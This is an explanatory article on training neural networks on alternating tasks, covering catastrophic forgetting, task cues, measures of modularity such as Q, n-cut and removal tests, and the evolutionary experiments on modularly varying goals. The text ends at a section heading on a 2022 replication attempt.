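# Training neural networks on alternating tasks: when separate subnetworks form and when the network forgets

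## What alternating training is and what it can produce

In alternating training, a neural network trains on one task for a block of steps, then on another, then on the first again, and the cycle repeats many times. The usual alternative is mixed training, which combines examples of all the tasks in every batch or presents them in random order. Both procedures can use the same examples the same number of times and differ only in the order. The question is whether alternating the tasks leaves the network with a separate part for each task, one computation that serves them all, or a computation for the latest task and little else.

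### Weights, loss and gradient steps

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input might be a picture, given as a list of pixel values. Layers of units multiply the values they receive by weights, add up the products and pass the result on, until the last layer produces a score. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights to knobs that set which output goes with which input.

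Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. It is a single number that falls as the outputs get closer to the right answers. Suppose the output is the probability *q* that a picture shows a ship. A common loss is −ln *q* if the picture shows a ship and −ln(1 − *q*) if it does not, so confident wrong answers produce the largest losses.

The gradient gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction:

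θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. *Linear regression*, a page in Google's machine learning course, describes gradient descent as a loop that calculates the loss, finds the direction that reduces it, updates the weights, and repeats until further rounds barely reduce the loss. Each step normally uses a batch, a small sample of the examples.

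Each update uses only the examples in the current batch. When training alternates between tasks A and B, the weights therefore follow the gradient of L_A alone during a block of A and the gradient of L_B alone during a block of B. Under mixed training they follow, on average, the gradient of ½L_A + ½L_B. The switching interval is the number of steps between task changes. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (Chen, 2026) arranges the possible schedules in order: all of A and then all of B, alternating blocks of a fixed length, a change of task at every step, and both tasks in every batch. As the blocks shorten and the learning rate falls towards zero, alternating training approaches the path that mixed training takes. Because alternating training covers such a wide range of procedures, a claim about it means little without the switching interval.

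### Three possible outcomes

A collection of pictures has ten equally common categories, including ships and aeroplanes. In one block, each picture is labelled "ship" or "not ship". In the next, the same pictures are labelled "aeroplane" or "not aeroplane". The right answer for a picture of a frog is "no" in both blocks. Only for pictures of ships and aeroplanes does the right answer change.

One possible outcome is overwriting. At the end of a ship block, the network gives high scores to ships. The aeroplane block then penalises high scores for ships and low scores for aeroplanes, and no term in the loss preserves what the network learned in the ship block. Catastrophic forgetting is a large drop in performance on an earlier task caused by training on a later one. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains that training on the new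 task tends to push the weights away from values that suited the old one. It also points out that the same network can learn both tasks when their examples are interleaved, so a lack of capacity is not the cause.

How much of the first task a network forgets while learning the second depends on how far the two disagree. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) defines tasks as contradictory when they require opposite orderings of the outputs for the same inputs. The running example fits this definition because ships must score above aeroplanes in one block and below them in the next. In the resistor networks, contradictory tasks produced the most forgetting, while tasks that kept the original ordering produced little or none.

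Overall accuracy can hide overwriting. A network that performs the aeroplane task perfectly but has completely forgotten the ship task still classifies 80% of the pictures in the ship task correctly, because eight of the ten categories have the same answer in both tasks. A network that always outputs "no" reaches 90%. Experimenters should therefore report results on ships and aeroplanes separately.

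Another outcome is a shared solution, which can take two forms. The weights may settle on a compromise, for instance a crude vehicle detector that outputs "yes" for both ships and aeroplanes and would be right on 90% of the pictures in either task. Or most of the weights may compute features that both tasks can use, such as hulls, wings and horizons, while a small number near the output change back and forth at every switch. Performance on the old task then drops after a switch, but recovers within a few steps once training on that task resumes. Relearning speed is how quickly this recovery happens.

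Shared solutions usually involve an entangled representation, in which the same units or weights serve several tasks, so changing one task's computation affects the others.

The remaining possibility is that the network forms a separable subnetwork for each task. A subnetwork is a subset of the units or weights that carries out an identifiable part of the computation. Two subnetworks are separable if removing either one harms its own task and leaves the other task nearly intact. Here, one group of units would recognise ships, another would recognise aeroplanes, and some mechanism would determine which group controls the output. Both groups could still share the early layers, which detect edges and patches of colour, so a researcher claiming separation would have to say at which layer it applies.

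These outcomes can occur together in one network, and performance alone often can't distinguish them. Two subnetworks with a mechanism for switching between them would recover quickly after each task change. So would a shared base with a few weights that change with the task, and so might an overwritten network that retains enough of its old features. Telling these apart requires examining the inside of the network, by removing parts or measuring separation in some other way.

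### With and without a task cue

The correct answer for a picture of a ship is "yes" in a ship block and "no" in an aeroplane block. If the picture is the only input, a network with fixed weights gives the same output in both blocks, so it is wrong in one of them, however large the network is.

*Task Agnostic Continual Learning via Meta Learning* (He, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2019) describes the general case, in which the correct answer is *y* = *f*(*x*, *c*), where *x* is the input and *c* is a hidden variable for the current task. If *c* changes while *x* stays the same, the answer can change, and no single setting of the weights can fit both answers from *x* alone. Many methods for preventing forgetting assume that such a setting exists for everything seen so far. On these tasks that assumption is false, and forgetting is unavoidable unless something infers the value of *c*.

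Mixed training has the same limit. Chen shows that when two sources of labels disagree about an input, the best single prediction under the averaged loss is the average of the two, *q* = (*p*_A + *p*_B)/2. For a ship, *p*_A is 1 and *p*_B is 0, so the best available output is ½, and the averaged loss on that picture can't fall below ln 2, about 0.69, however long training lasts. If mixed training without a cue stalls on ships and aeroplanes, the cause is therefore the tasks' conflicting labels rather than the mixing.

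A task cue, an input that identifies the current task, removes the contradiction. With a cue, the same ship is a different input in a ship block than in an aeroplane block, so one fixed set of weights can produce the correct output in both. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022) attached two extra numbers to each picture, [1 0] for one task and [0 1] for the other. Cues can also identify more than two tasks. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), a single network trained on 11 randomly interleaved tasks had 76 inputs, 11 of which served only to identify the task.

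The cue can also be outside the network, as when an experimenter gives each task its own output unit and reads only the unit for the current task. Van de Ven and colleagues use the term task-incremental learning for problems where the task's identity is available at test time. They note that an easy way to solve such problems without any forgetting is to use a completely separate network for each task. An experiment with separate output units is a very different test from one with a single output and no cue, even though both may be called "alternating tasks".

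A cue makes a solution for both tasks possible, but gradient descent may not find that solution. The cue never varies within a block, so the network can reach a low loss without using it. Flesch and colleagues saw this in 2022 in a small network that started from small random weights and trained on one long block of each task. After training, the network sorted the first task's pictures by the second task's rule, regardless of the cue. When the examples were interleaved, the same kind of network learned to use the cue.

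Chen's 2026 experiments with a language model of about seven billion weights suggest the opposite. The conflict was between two correct ways of writing the answer to a problem, and marking the intended convention in the prompt almost eliminated the effect of training order. The results probably differ because the language model had learned before the experiment to adjust its output to its prompt, whereas a small network starting from random weights had not.

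Without a cue, something in the network has to change at every switch, and the amount of change separates the outcomes. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, studied a network simple enough to make this visible. It trained on alternating blocks and received neither a cue nor a signal that the task had changed. Its output was

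*y* = *c*₁W₁*x* + *c*₂W₂*x*

where W₁ and W₂ are two tables of weights and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are gates. A gate is a variable that multiplies the output of part of a network and so turns that part up or down.

After a switch, gradient descent can reduce the loss of such a network in two ways. It can rewrite both tables to suit the current task, which Sandbrink and colleagues call the forgetful regime. Or, if each table already suits one of the tasks, it can barely change the tables and move the gates from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which they call the flexible regime. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the forgetful regime changes 2,000 weights, while the flexible regime mainly changes two gates. The loss at the end of a long block may be equally low in both regimes. Even in the flexible regime, the first outputs after a switch are wrong, because the gates move only in response to errors.

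He and colleagues set their switching variables using a window of recent examples and their correct answers. They also propose a different standard of success, "faster remembering", which measures how quickly a network recovers an old task once it has some evidence of which task it faces. This test is fairer when tasks contradict each other and no cue identifies the current one, because no network could then pass the stricter test. A network with a shared solution could also score well, so a high score does not by itself establish that separate subnetworks exist.

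### Four lines of research on the question

Continual learning is the study of learning step by step from data whose distribution changes over time, so that new learning adds to the old. Its standard experiments present each task once, in sequence, whereas alternating training returns to every task. Van de Ven and colleagues observe that for many continual learning methods, it is unclear how they would benefit if an earlier task came back.

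Multi-task learning trains a model on several tasks at once, usually through mixed training. *Efficient Multi-Task Modeling through Automated Fusion of Trained Models* (2025) divides the field into hard parameter sharing, where tasks use common weights, and soft parameter sharing, where each task has its own weights. In soft sharing, each task keeps its own early layers and also uses features from related tasks, according to the survey *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024). The usual concern about hard sharing is negative transfer, where a task performs worse when trained with others than when trained alone.

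The evidence does not always support blaming negative transfer on conflict between tasks. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) attributes poor joint performance to a shared base whose weights are a compromise between tasks, and cites a cosine of −0.0002 between the gradients for electrical resistivity and hardness. A cosine of −1 would mean that the two tasks pull the weights in exactly opposite directions, but a cosine near zero means that a small step for one task barely changes the other's loss. That fits unrelated tasks better than conflicting ones.

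Mixture-of-experts models are designed so that different tasks can use separate subnetworks. They contain several parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a learned router that chooses which experts process each input. *T-REX* (2024) presents this as more flexible than a fully shared network because the choice can vary from one example to the next. But the design does not guarantee one expert per task. Sandbrink and colleagues describe an identification problem, in which many different assignments of tasks to experts fit the data about equally well, so little in training favors giving each task its own expert.

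The idea of modularly varying goals comes from simulations of evolution and became well known through a 2005 experiment. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) describes them as goals that change over time but share the same set of sub-problems. The hypothesis is that such changes favour a system with a separate part for each sub-problem. A network could have this structure without having a separate part for each task, and vice versa. It is doubtful whether the ship and aeroplane tasks count as modularly varying goals, because nobody has specified which sub-problems they share.

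### Why separable parts would be useful

Two separate networks would be enough if the only aim were to keep the tasks apart. A single network is attractive because related tasks can help each other. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of a pianist who learns the violin faster than a beginner would. The hope behind alternating training is that one network might share what the tasks have in common and keep the rest separate, without an engineer having to decide which parts to share.

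One reason to want separate subnetworks is that they could make a network easier to inspect. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes ordinary networks as dense, with each unit connected to thousands of others and most units seeming to perform many functions. OpenAI's researchers forced most of the weights in small language models to zero, then looked for the smallest circuit that could still do a given simple task. For one task, closing a string of computer code with the right kind of quotation mark, they found a circuit that still worked when they removed the rest of the model. Deleting the circuit's few connections made the model fail. The researchers got this circuit by restricting connections, not by alternating tasks, but it shows how a separable part could help someone understand a network, by being small enough to follow from input to output.

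Separable parts could also make a network easier to edit. Van de Ven and colleagues note that trained networks often turn out to have errors or biases, and that it is difficult to update a network to correct them. With an entangled representation, a correction to the ship task may disturb the aeroplane task in ways that only show up later. If the parts were separable, an engineer could retrain or remove one and have some reason to expect the other to behave as before.

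Separable parts might also make a network quicker to adapt. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) treats organisation into sparsely connected functional units as a main reason organisms adapt so readily to new environments. For neural networks, the corresponding benefit would be keeping what they have already learned, since new training could change one part and leave the others alone. Van de Ven and colleagues report that companies with new data to add currently tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on all the data, despite the cost.

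## Measuring whether subnetworks have separated

Researchers can inspect, edit or retrain one part of a network on its own only if the parts are separate. They look for separation in the network's structure, meaning how strongly its units connect to one another, or in its function, meaning what the units contribute to each task. Structure is easier to measure because it requires only the weights. But whether the parts are separable depends on function, specifically on how removing one part affects each task, so a structural score is at best a hint that they are.

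### Counting connections with the score Q

The most common structural measure treats the network as a graph, with units as nodes and weights as connections. The modularity score Q compares the share of connections that fall inside groups of nodes with the share expected by chance:

Q = Σ [*l*/*L* − (*d*/2*L*)²]

The sum runs over the groups. *L* is the number of connections in the whole graph, and *l* is the number inside the group. A node's degree is its number of connections, and *d* is the sum of the degrees of the group's nodes. The squared term is the share of connections that would fall inside the group if every node kept its degree but connected to random partners.

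Suppose two groups of four nodes have 12 connections in all, 5 inside each group and 2 between them. A connection inside a group adds two to that group's *d*, and a connection between groups adds one to each, so *d* is 12 for both. Each group contributes 5/12 − (12/24)² = 0.167, and Q = 0.33. If there are instead 3 connections inside each group and 6 between them, *d* is still 12, but each group contributes 3/12 − 0.25 = 0. Q is then 0 because half of the connections are inside the groups, the same fraction expected by chance. Béna and Goodman (2025) point out in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* that Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/*g* for *g* groups of equal size, so the maximum for two groups is 0.5.

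Researchers measure separation by adding up the absolute values of the weights. Counting connections would not work in most neural networks, because every unit connects to every unit in the next layer whether or not subnetworks have separated.

Experimenters also don't know the groups in advance, so they search for the grouping with the highest Q. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) uses a standard method that starts with each node in its own group, repeatedly merges the pair of groups that raises Q the most, and stops when no merger raises it. Searching inflates the score because putting all the nodes in one group always gives Q = 0, so the best grouping can't score below zero, and even random connections usually allow some grouping that scores above it. A Q of 0.2 is therefore hard to interpret without the score of an untrained network of the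 same shape.

Layers also distort the score. The chance term is calculated as if any node could connect to any other, but units in a simple feedforward network connect only to neighbouring layers. For example, a network with four layers of equal size, and equally strong connections from every unit to every unit in the next layer, has no separate subnetworks. But grouping the first two layers together and the last two together still gives Q = 2 × (1/3 − 1/4) = 0.17.

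*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) proposes a score for feedforward networks called isolation, which divides the weight inside a group by all the weight that touches the group. In the example with 12 connections, isolation is 5/7 = 0.71 for the first arrangement and 3/9 = 0.33 for the second. Isolation is easier to interpret than Q, but it does not subtract the value expected by chance, so the second arrangement scores 0.33 even though its Q is zero.

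Neither score measures how the groups divide the tasks. Two groups could be almost unconnected while each does half the work on ships and half on aeroplanes. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) therefore reports Q alongside separability scores, one of which measures how much each group connects to one output rather than the other.

### Finding groups with the graph Laplacian

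Another way to find groups uses the graph Laplacian, D − A, where A is the matrix of connection strengths and D is a diagonal matrix of each node's total strength. Multiplying the Laplacian by a list of numbers, one per node, gives the sum of the differences between each node's number and its neighbours' numbers, weighted by connection strength.

An eigenvector is a set of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If a network consists of two unconnected groups, and every node in one group is given 1 and every node in the other 0, neighbouring nodes have equal values. The matrix therefore turns every value into zero, so the eigenvalue is zero. A network has as many zero eigenvalues as unconnected groups, and weak connections between the groups raise all but one of these eigenvalues slightly.

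For example, a network might have two groups of four nodes, with connections of strength 1 between all pairs within a group and 0.01 between all pairs across groups. If each row of the Laplacian is divided by its node's total connection strength, the eigenvalues are 0, about 0.03, and six copies of about 1.33. The largest gap comes after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two groups. If all the connections are equally strong, the eigenvalues are 0 and seven copies of about 1.14, which indicates one group.

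Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, looked for this gap in networks that received four independent numbers and had to compute a different function of each. They clustered the units in each layer by the similarity of their incoming weights, so a fully separated network should have had four eigenvalues near 0 and the rest near 1. Networks trained in the ordinary way, without noise in their units, showed no such gap. Many solutions to this task mix the inputs in the early layers and unmix them later, so a network can do well on a task with independent parts without forming separate subnetworks.

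*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) assigns units to groups using the eigenvectors with the 12 smallest eigenvalues. These give each unit 12 coordinates, and a standard clustering algorithm groups units whose coordinates are close together. The paper scores the grouping by its normalised cut, or n-cut. To calculate it, divide the weight leaving each group by the summed degree of the group's nodes, then add up the results. A lower n-cut means more separation. The two arrangements of 12 connections have n-cuts of 2/12 + 2/12 = 0.33 and 6/12 + 6/12 = 1.

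Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with untrained ones and with 50 copies of itself with the weights shuffled within each layer. The shuffled copies matter because a layer with a few large weights and many small ones can look clustered wherever those weights lie. Trained networks typically had lower n-cuts than untrained ones. They were less reliably lower than their shuffled copies, and mostly after training with dropout (which switches off random units at each step) or pruning (which deletes small weights).

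The advantage over shuffled copies also varied with the data. In the earlier *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), every network trained on pictures of clothing had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffled copies, but only one in ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, did. Even the networks with lower n-cuts than their copies were still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

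An n-cut can also be low merely because a handful of units have become disconnected from everything else. Filan and colleagues sometimes got values near zero for this reason and retrained those networks. Anyone using the measure should check the sizes of the groups as well as the score. When the researchers trained networks on a simple mixture of two datasets, the results were ambiguous, so it is uncertain how well the measure responds to training on two tasks.

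### Removing units and testing every task

A removal test directly checks whether subnetworks meet the definition of separability. The experimenter disables a group of units, leaves the other weights unchanged, and records the loss on every task. The invented numbers below illustrate the patterns to look for in a network that separates ships from aeroplanes.

| Units removed | Loss on ships | Loss on aeroplanes |
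|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Group 1, late layer | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Group 2, late layer | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Random group of the same size, late layer | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Group 3, early layer | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Groups 1 and 2 are separable, and the two tasks share Group 3. The result for Group 1 would not be enough alone, because the ship task might be more sensitive to any damage. The result for Group 2 makes that explanation unlikely, and the random group shows how much damage to expect from losing that many units. If removing either Group 1 or Group 2 had raised both losses to about 0.6, the representation would be entangled at that layer.

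In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) removed groups of neurons found by clustering to check whether they do anything distinctive. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. The clustered groups were more likely than chance to be among the most important, but their average importance was not always higher than that of random groups. Clustering can therefore suggest which groups to test, but researchers still need to remove them to see whether they are distinctive.

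Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, have since run removal tests on a much larger scale. They tested six language models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks involving language or formal, physical or social reasoning. They paired each problem with a nearly identical one that had a different correct answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored every unit by multiplying the change in its activity between the paired problems by the gradient of the output with respect to that activity. They then took the highest-scoring 0.1% of units for one task, replaced their activity with the activity from the paired problem, and measured accuracy on each of the other tasks.

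Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they came from different domains. Setting the units to zero or to their average activity gave similar results. The separation was clearest for language and weaker for social reasoning, where the drops were 7.9% within the domain and 2.0% outside it.

This is good evidence of functional separation in large models, but they learned to predict text from a huge, varied collection, without alternating between the four domains. If an alternating network shows a similar pattern, the alternation may not be the cause.

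Removal tests can also mislead. If a network contains two copies of its ship detector, removing one may do little harm, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the removed units play no part in recognising ships. Béna and Goodman warn that removing one group at a time can give a biased picture of cause and effect, even when two groups show opposite patterns of damage. The test can also be circular. An experimenter who picks the units that matter most for a set of ship pictures, then tests their removal on the same pictures, will find damage in almost any network, so the test should use new pictures.

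### Learning which weights a task needs

Removing units can miss separation at a finer level, because two tasks can use the same unit through different weights. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) tests individual weights instead. The network is trained on all the tasks and its weights are frozen. Each weight then gets an adjustable probability of being kept, starting at 0.9, and only these probabilities are trained on one task. At each step, the method uses them to draw a mask of zeros and ones and multiplies the weights by it. A penalty lowers the probability of keeping any weight the task doesn't need. After training, the weights with a probability above one half form the task's subnetwork.

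Inverting the mask gives a removal test, which deletes the weights the first task needed and keeps the rest. If the subnetworks are separate, the network should then do badly on the first task but still do well on the second. Csordás and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned to add two separate pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. With the weights for the first pair removed, a feedforward network got 20% of the first sums right and 94% of the second. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, got 2% and 100%.

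This separation is clear but not obviously desirable, because the networks learned the same operation, addition, twice. When the two tasks were addition and multiplication, with common inputs and outputs and a cue indicating which operation to perform, the networks shared more weights near the input and output than in between. Csordás and colleagues concluded that tasks share weights mainly because they share inputs and outputs, and that similarity between the tasks matters much less. In alternating training, giving each task its own inputs and outputs may therefore produce separation whatever the schedule.

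They also measured the overlap between masks in two ways. Intersection over union divides the number of weights that both tasks use by the number that either uses. Intersection over minimum divides the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller subnetwork. If recognising ships uses 100 weights, recognising aeroplanes uses 400, and 80 of these are shared, the first score is 80/420 = 0.19 and the second is 80/100 = 0.80. The first score alone would suggest that the tasks are largely separate, even though most of the ship subnetwork is also used for aeroplanes.

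Learning a mask is a form of training, so a mask's high accuracy may be due more to the search for the mask than to the network itself. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) noted that masks can uncover subnetworks that perform well even in networks with random weights. They checked that masks worked substantially better on their trained networks before relying on the masks.

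### What drives a unit and what it affects

Units can also be grouped by how similarly they behave. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, distinguish two kinds of similarity. Units are similar upstream if the same inputs drive them, for instance if their activity rises and falls together across a set of pictures. They are similar downstream if changing their activity has similar effects on the output or the loss. Two units that both respond to a blue background would be similar upstream but different downstream if one raised the score for ships and the other raised the score for aeroplanes.

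Lange and colleagues computed eight versions of these similarities in over 300 networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. For each version in each network, they chose the groups of units that gave the highest Q. The upstream versions mostly produced similar groups, and so did the downstream versions, but the upstream groups were very different from the downstream ones. Much of the agreement among the downstream versions was already present in untrained networks.

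Their dropout results give another reason to be cautious about Q. Dropout raised the score more than any other setting they tried, although they had expected it to lower the score by spreading each function over many units. The score rose because units within a group had become near-copies of one another, which creates distinct clusters without dividing the work between tasks.

### When the measures disagree

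In 2022, people trying to repeat the result on modularly varying goals compared a score based on weights with one based on derivatives, which measure how much one unit's activity affects another's. A network could have statistically significant modularity by one score and none by the other. Similarly, Daniel Filan, one of the researchers behind the clusterability findings, has said that repeating those experiments with a different measure showed no modularity beyond chance. So the claim that ordinary training makes networks structurally modular depends heavily on how one measures modularity.

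Béna and Goodman (2025) tested whether separated structure produces separated function at all. They built networks from two modules of 25 units each, with dense connections inside the modules and a chosen fraction *p* of the possible connections between them. Each module received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit, "odd" or "even".

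For this design, Q = (1 − *p*)/2(1 + *p*). To measure function, the researchers tested how accurately they could read each digit from each module, then rescaled accuracy so that chance was 0 and perfect was 1. A module's specialisation is the difference between its two scores. For example, a module that scores 0.9 on its own digit and 0.1 on the other has a specialisation of 0.8. Two other measures used removal and correlations in activity.

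All three measures showed only weak specialisation even at Q above 0.4 (the maximum is 0.5). In the 2021 experiments, with 100 units per module, two of the three began to rise only above Q = 0.49. A likely reason is that Q measures the proportion of connections that cross between modules, while function depends on how much information those connections carry. At Q = 0.49, about 1% of the possible connections between modules remain, which is 100 in each direction, far more than the task needs to send one bit.

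Specialisation also depended on the task and on how scarce units and connections were, and it changed while a network was processing a single input. When many connections linked the modules, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. In a recurrent network, the result can therefore depend on the step at which the experimenter measures specialisation.

Units can also specialise in function before the connections between groups separate, as they did in *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*. A structural score taken early in training could have missed that specialisation. Because structure and function can differ in so many ways, a high Q is a reason to run a removal test, which may still be worth running when Q is low.

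### Why fast relearning is not enough

If performance on ships returns within a few steps of every switch, that doesn't establish that a ship subnetwork survived the aeroplane block, because retraining the output weights can produce good performance even when the units feeding them are untrained. Béna and Goodman (2021) planned to test what each module had learned by freezing it and retraining only its output weights to recognise a digit. This worked extremely well even when the module's recurrent weights were random and untrained, because the units retained enough information about the picture for the output weights to identify the digit. Béna and Goodman had to force each module's output through a bottleneck of five units before they considered the test meaningful.

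An alternating network could likewise recover its accuracy on ships by adjusting its last layer, even if a block of training on aeroplanes had erased everything specific to ships. If it relearned ships faster than an untrained network learned them, that would show that something useful remained, but not that it was in a separate subnetwork.

### A minimum protocol

An experiment on whether alternating training separates subnetworks needs at least the following:

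1. **Matched performance on every task.** Qian and colleagues found that stronger noise made networks more modular and also less accurate, so a difference in modularity between two networks may only reflect a difference in how well they learned. The experimenter should test both tasks at the end of each block. If the network has lost one of them, the result is forgetting, and there are not yet two working subnetworks to separate.

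2. **An untrained network of the same shape.** This shows how much Q, clustering or a learned mask finds before any learning. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer adds a useful second check on structural scores.

3. **A network given mixed training.** It should have the same examples, task cue, outputs and number of steps as the alternating network. Otherwise the experimenter can't tell the effect of alternation from the effect of learning two tasks.

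4. **Several seeds.** A seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Filan and colleagues trained five networks per condition in their main experiments, and Csordás and colleagues usually ran ten. The number of networks is the sample size, however many units each one contains.

5. **A removal test.** The experimenter should choose the groups using one set of examples, remove them while testing on another, and report the loss on every task alongside the loss from removing random groups of the same size in the same layer. Alternation gets the credit only if the damage is more selective than in the networks given mixed training.

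## Choosing the tasks: goals that share sub-problems, and attempts to repeat the evolutionary result

An experimenter needs tasks that encourage a network to form separate subnetworks, as well as a way to measure the separation. The best-known proposal is to use modularly varying goals, which change over time but always combine the same sub-problems. Only a few experiments have tried anything similar with gradient descent.

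### The 2005 experiments

Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of networks, scores each one on the current goal, and replaces the worst with randomly altered copies of the best. The algorithm never calculates a gradient, so a network improves only when a random change raises its score.

One experiment evolved logic circuits out of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. The circuits had four inputs and two alternating goals:

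G₁ = (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

G₂ = (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W)

XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Of the 16 possible inputs, 4 make G₁ true and 12 make G₂ true, so switching goals changes the correct answer for 8 of the 16. Both goals still need the same two XORs and differ only in the operation that combines them.

Circuits that evolved under G₁ alone were typically compact and had no recognisable parts. When the goal switched every 20 generations, the typical circuit had three parts: one XOR for each pair of inputs, and a final part that changed between AND and OR. In the examples that Kashtan and colleagues reproduced in 2009, the circuit without parts had 10 gates and the modular one had 11.

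The other experiment evolved small neural networks to look at a "retina" of eight pixels, four wide and two high. A left object is present if the four left pixels match any pattern in a fixed set, and a right object is defined in the same way. The goals were "left AND right" and "left OR right":

| Left object | Right object | Left AND right | Left OR right | Number of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
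| No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |

Networks that evolved under "left AND right" alone were not modular. Those that evolved under the alternating goals had one module for each side of the retina and a small final part that combined them, so only the final part had to change when the goal switched.

Kashtan and Alon also found that changing the goals at random, without common sub-problems, did not seem to be enough to produce modules. The 2005 experiments are therefore evidence that alternating between goals separates a network when the goals share sub-problems, but not that alternation does so in general. The experiments also penalized networks that had more than a threshold number of components, so the changing goals were not the only pressure on the networks' structure.

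Two later papers from the same group studied other effects of varying goals. *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (Kashtan, Noor and Alon, 2007) examined how many generations evolution needs to reach a goal. For logic circuits starting from random genomes, evolution reached a perfect solution sooner when the goals varied modularly, and the speed-up was larger for harder goals. It was roughly proportional to T^0.7, where T is the time needed under a fixed goal. A goal that took 10 times as long under fixed conditions therefore had about 5 times the speed-up, and took only about twice as long under varying goals.

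Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested evolved systems on new goals. Systems that had evolved under modularly varying goals adapted quickly to new combinations of familiar sub-problems. Their genomes contained "trigger" positions, where a small mutation changed one module substantially and had little effect on the others. This suggests a similar test for neural networks, which is to keep one combination of the sub-problems out of training and then measure how quickly the network learns it. The test is useful because a network could perform well on the alternating goals with a solution that works only for them.

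### Why shared sub-problems should matter

The basic argument is that modules shrink the search after each switch. If a network has a separate module for each sub-problem, and a switch affects only the module that combines their outputs, the optimiser only has to find new weights for that module. If the module contains a tenth of the weights, the search has a tenth as many dimensions. In an entangled network, changing one part of the behaviour may require adjusting most of the weights. Networks with the right modules should therefore recover fastest after each switch, and an evolutionary algorithm would favour them.

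Kashtan and colleagues (2009) built a model simple enough to solve exactly. It is also the closest thing in their work to ordinary neural-network training, because the weights follow a gradient. The system is a table of weights A that turns an input *v* into an output A*v*, and its fitness is

F = F₀ − |A*v* − *u*|² − ε Σ *a*²

where *u* is the desired output, F₀ is the maximum benefit and the last term is a small cost on the weights *a*. Climbing this fitness function is the same as gradient descent on squared error with a penalty on large weights.

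Suppose there are two inputs and two outputs. Goal 1 is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), and goal 2 is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). The first output is *a*₁₁*v*₁ + *a*₁₂*v*₂, so the goals require:

Goal 1: *a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂ = 1

Goal 2: *a*₁₁ − *a*₁₂ = 1

Many pairs of weights satisfy goal 1. The modular choice is (1, 0), which makes the first output depend only on the first input. But its squares sum to 1, compared with ½ for (½, ½), so the weight penalty favours mixing the two inputs equally. If training alternates between the goals, the weights move back and forth between the line of solutions for goal 1 and the line for goal 2 until they settle near (1, 0), where the lines cross. The same reasoning gives (0, 1) for the second output, so the network ends up with two independent parts.

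The model also explains the speed-up. Under a single goal, the weights quickly reach the line of solutions, but then only the small penalty ε moves them along it, so reaching the optimum takes time of order 1/ε. Under alternating goals, the error pulls the weights towards the crossing point, so the time no longer depends on ε.

If the goals stop alternating, the weights drift back towards the mixed solution, again over a time of order 1/ε. Ending training with a long block on one task may therefore erase the structure that alternation produced. Measuring modularity at several points, including just before the final block, would reveal this loss.

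For systems with three or more inputs, two randomly chosen goals usually have no solution in common. The weights end up moving around the region where the two sets of solutions are closest, and performance there is usually poor on both goals. Kashtan and colleagues call this "confusion". It corresponds to a network without a task cue alternating between contradictory tasks.

The model shows that the goals can determine whether the result is modular, but not that alternation favors a modular solution when a non-modular one would also work. In the example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the only weights that satisfy both goals, so any procedure that fits both will find a modular network. When two goals share a single solution that is not modular, alternating between them leads quickly to that solution. If switches are very fast, the model behaves as it would under mixed training. The limitation matters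 for large neural networks because they usually have many solutions.

Kashtan and colleagues also considered goals whose modular solutions differ slightly. For example, one goal might require a module to multiply its input by 1, and the other by 1.1. The system still became modular quickly, then moved back and forth between the two solutions. This case is closer to the AND/OR experiments, where part of the network has to change at each switch.

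### The 2022 attempt to repeat the retina result

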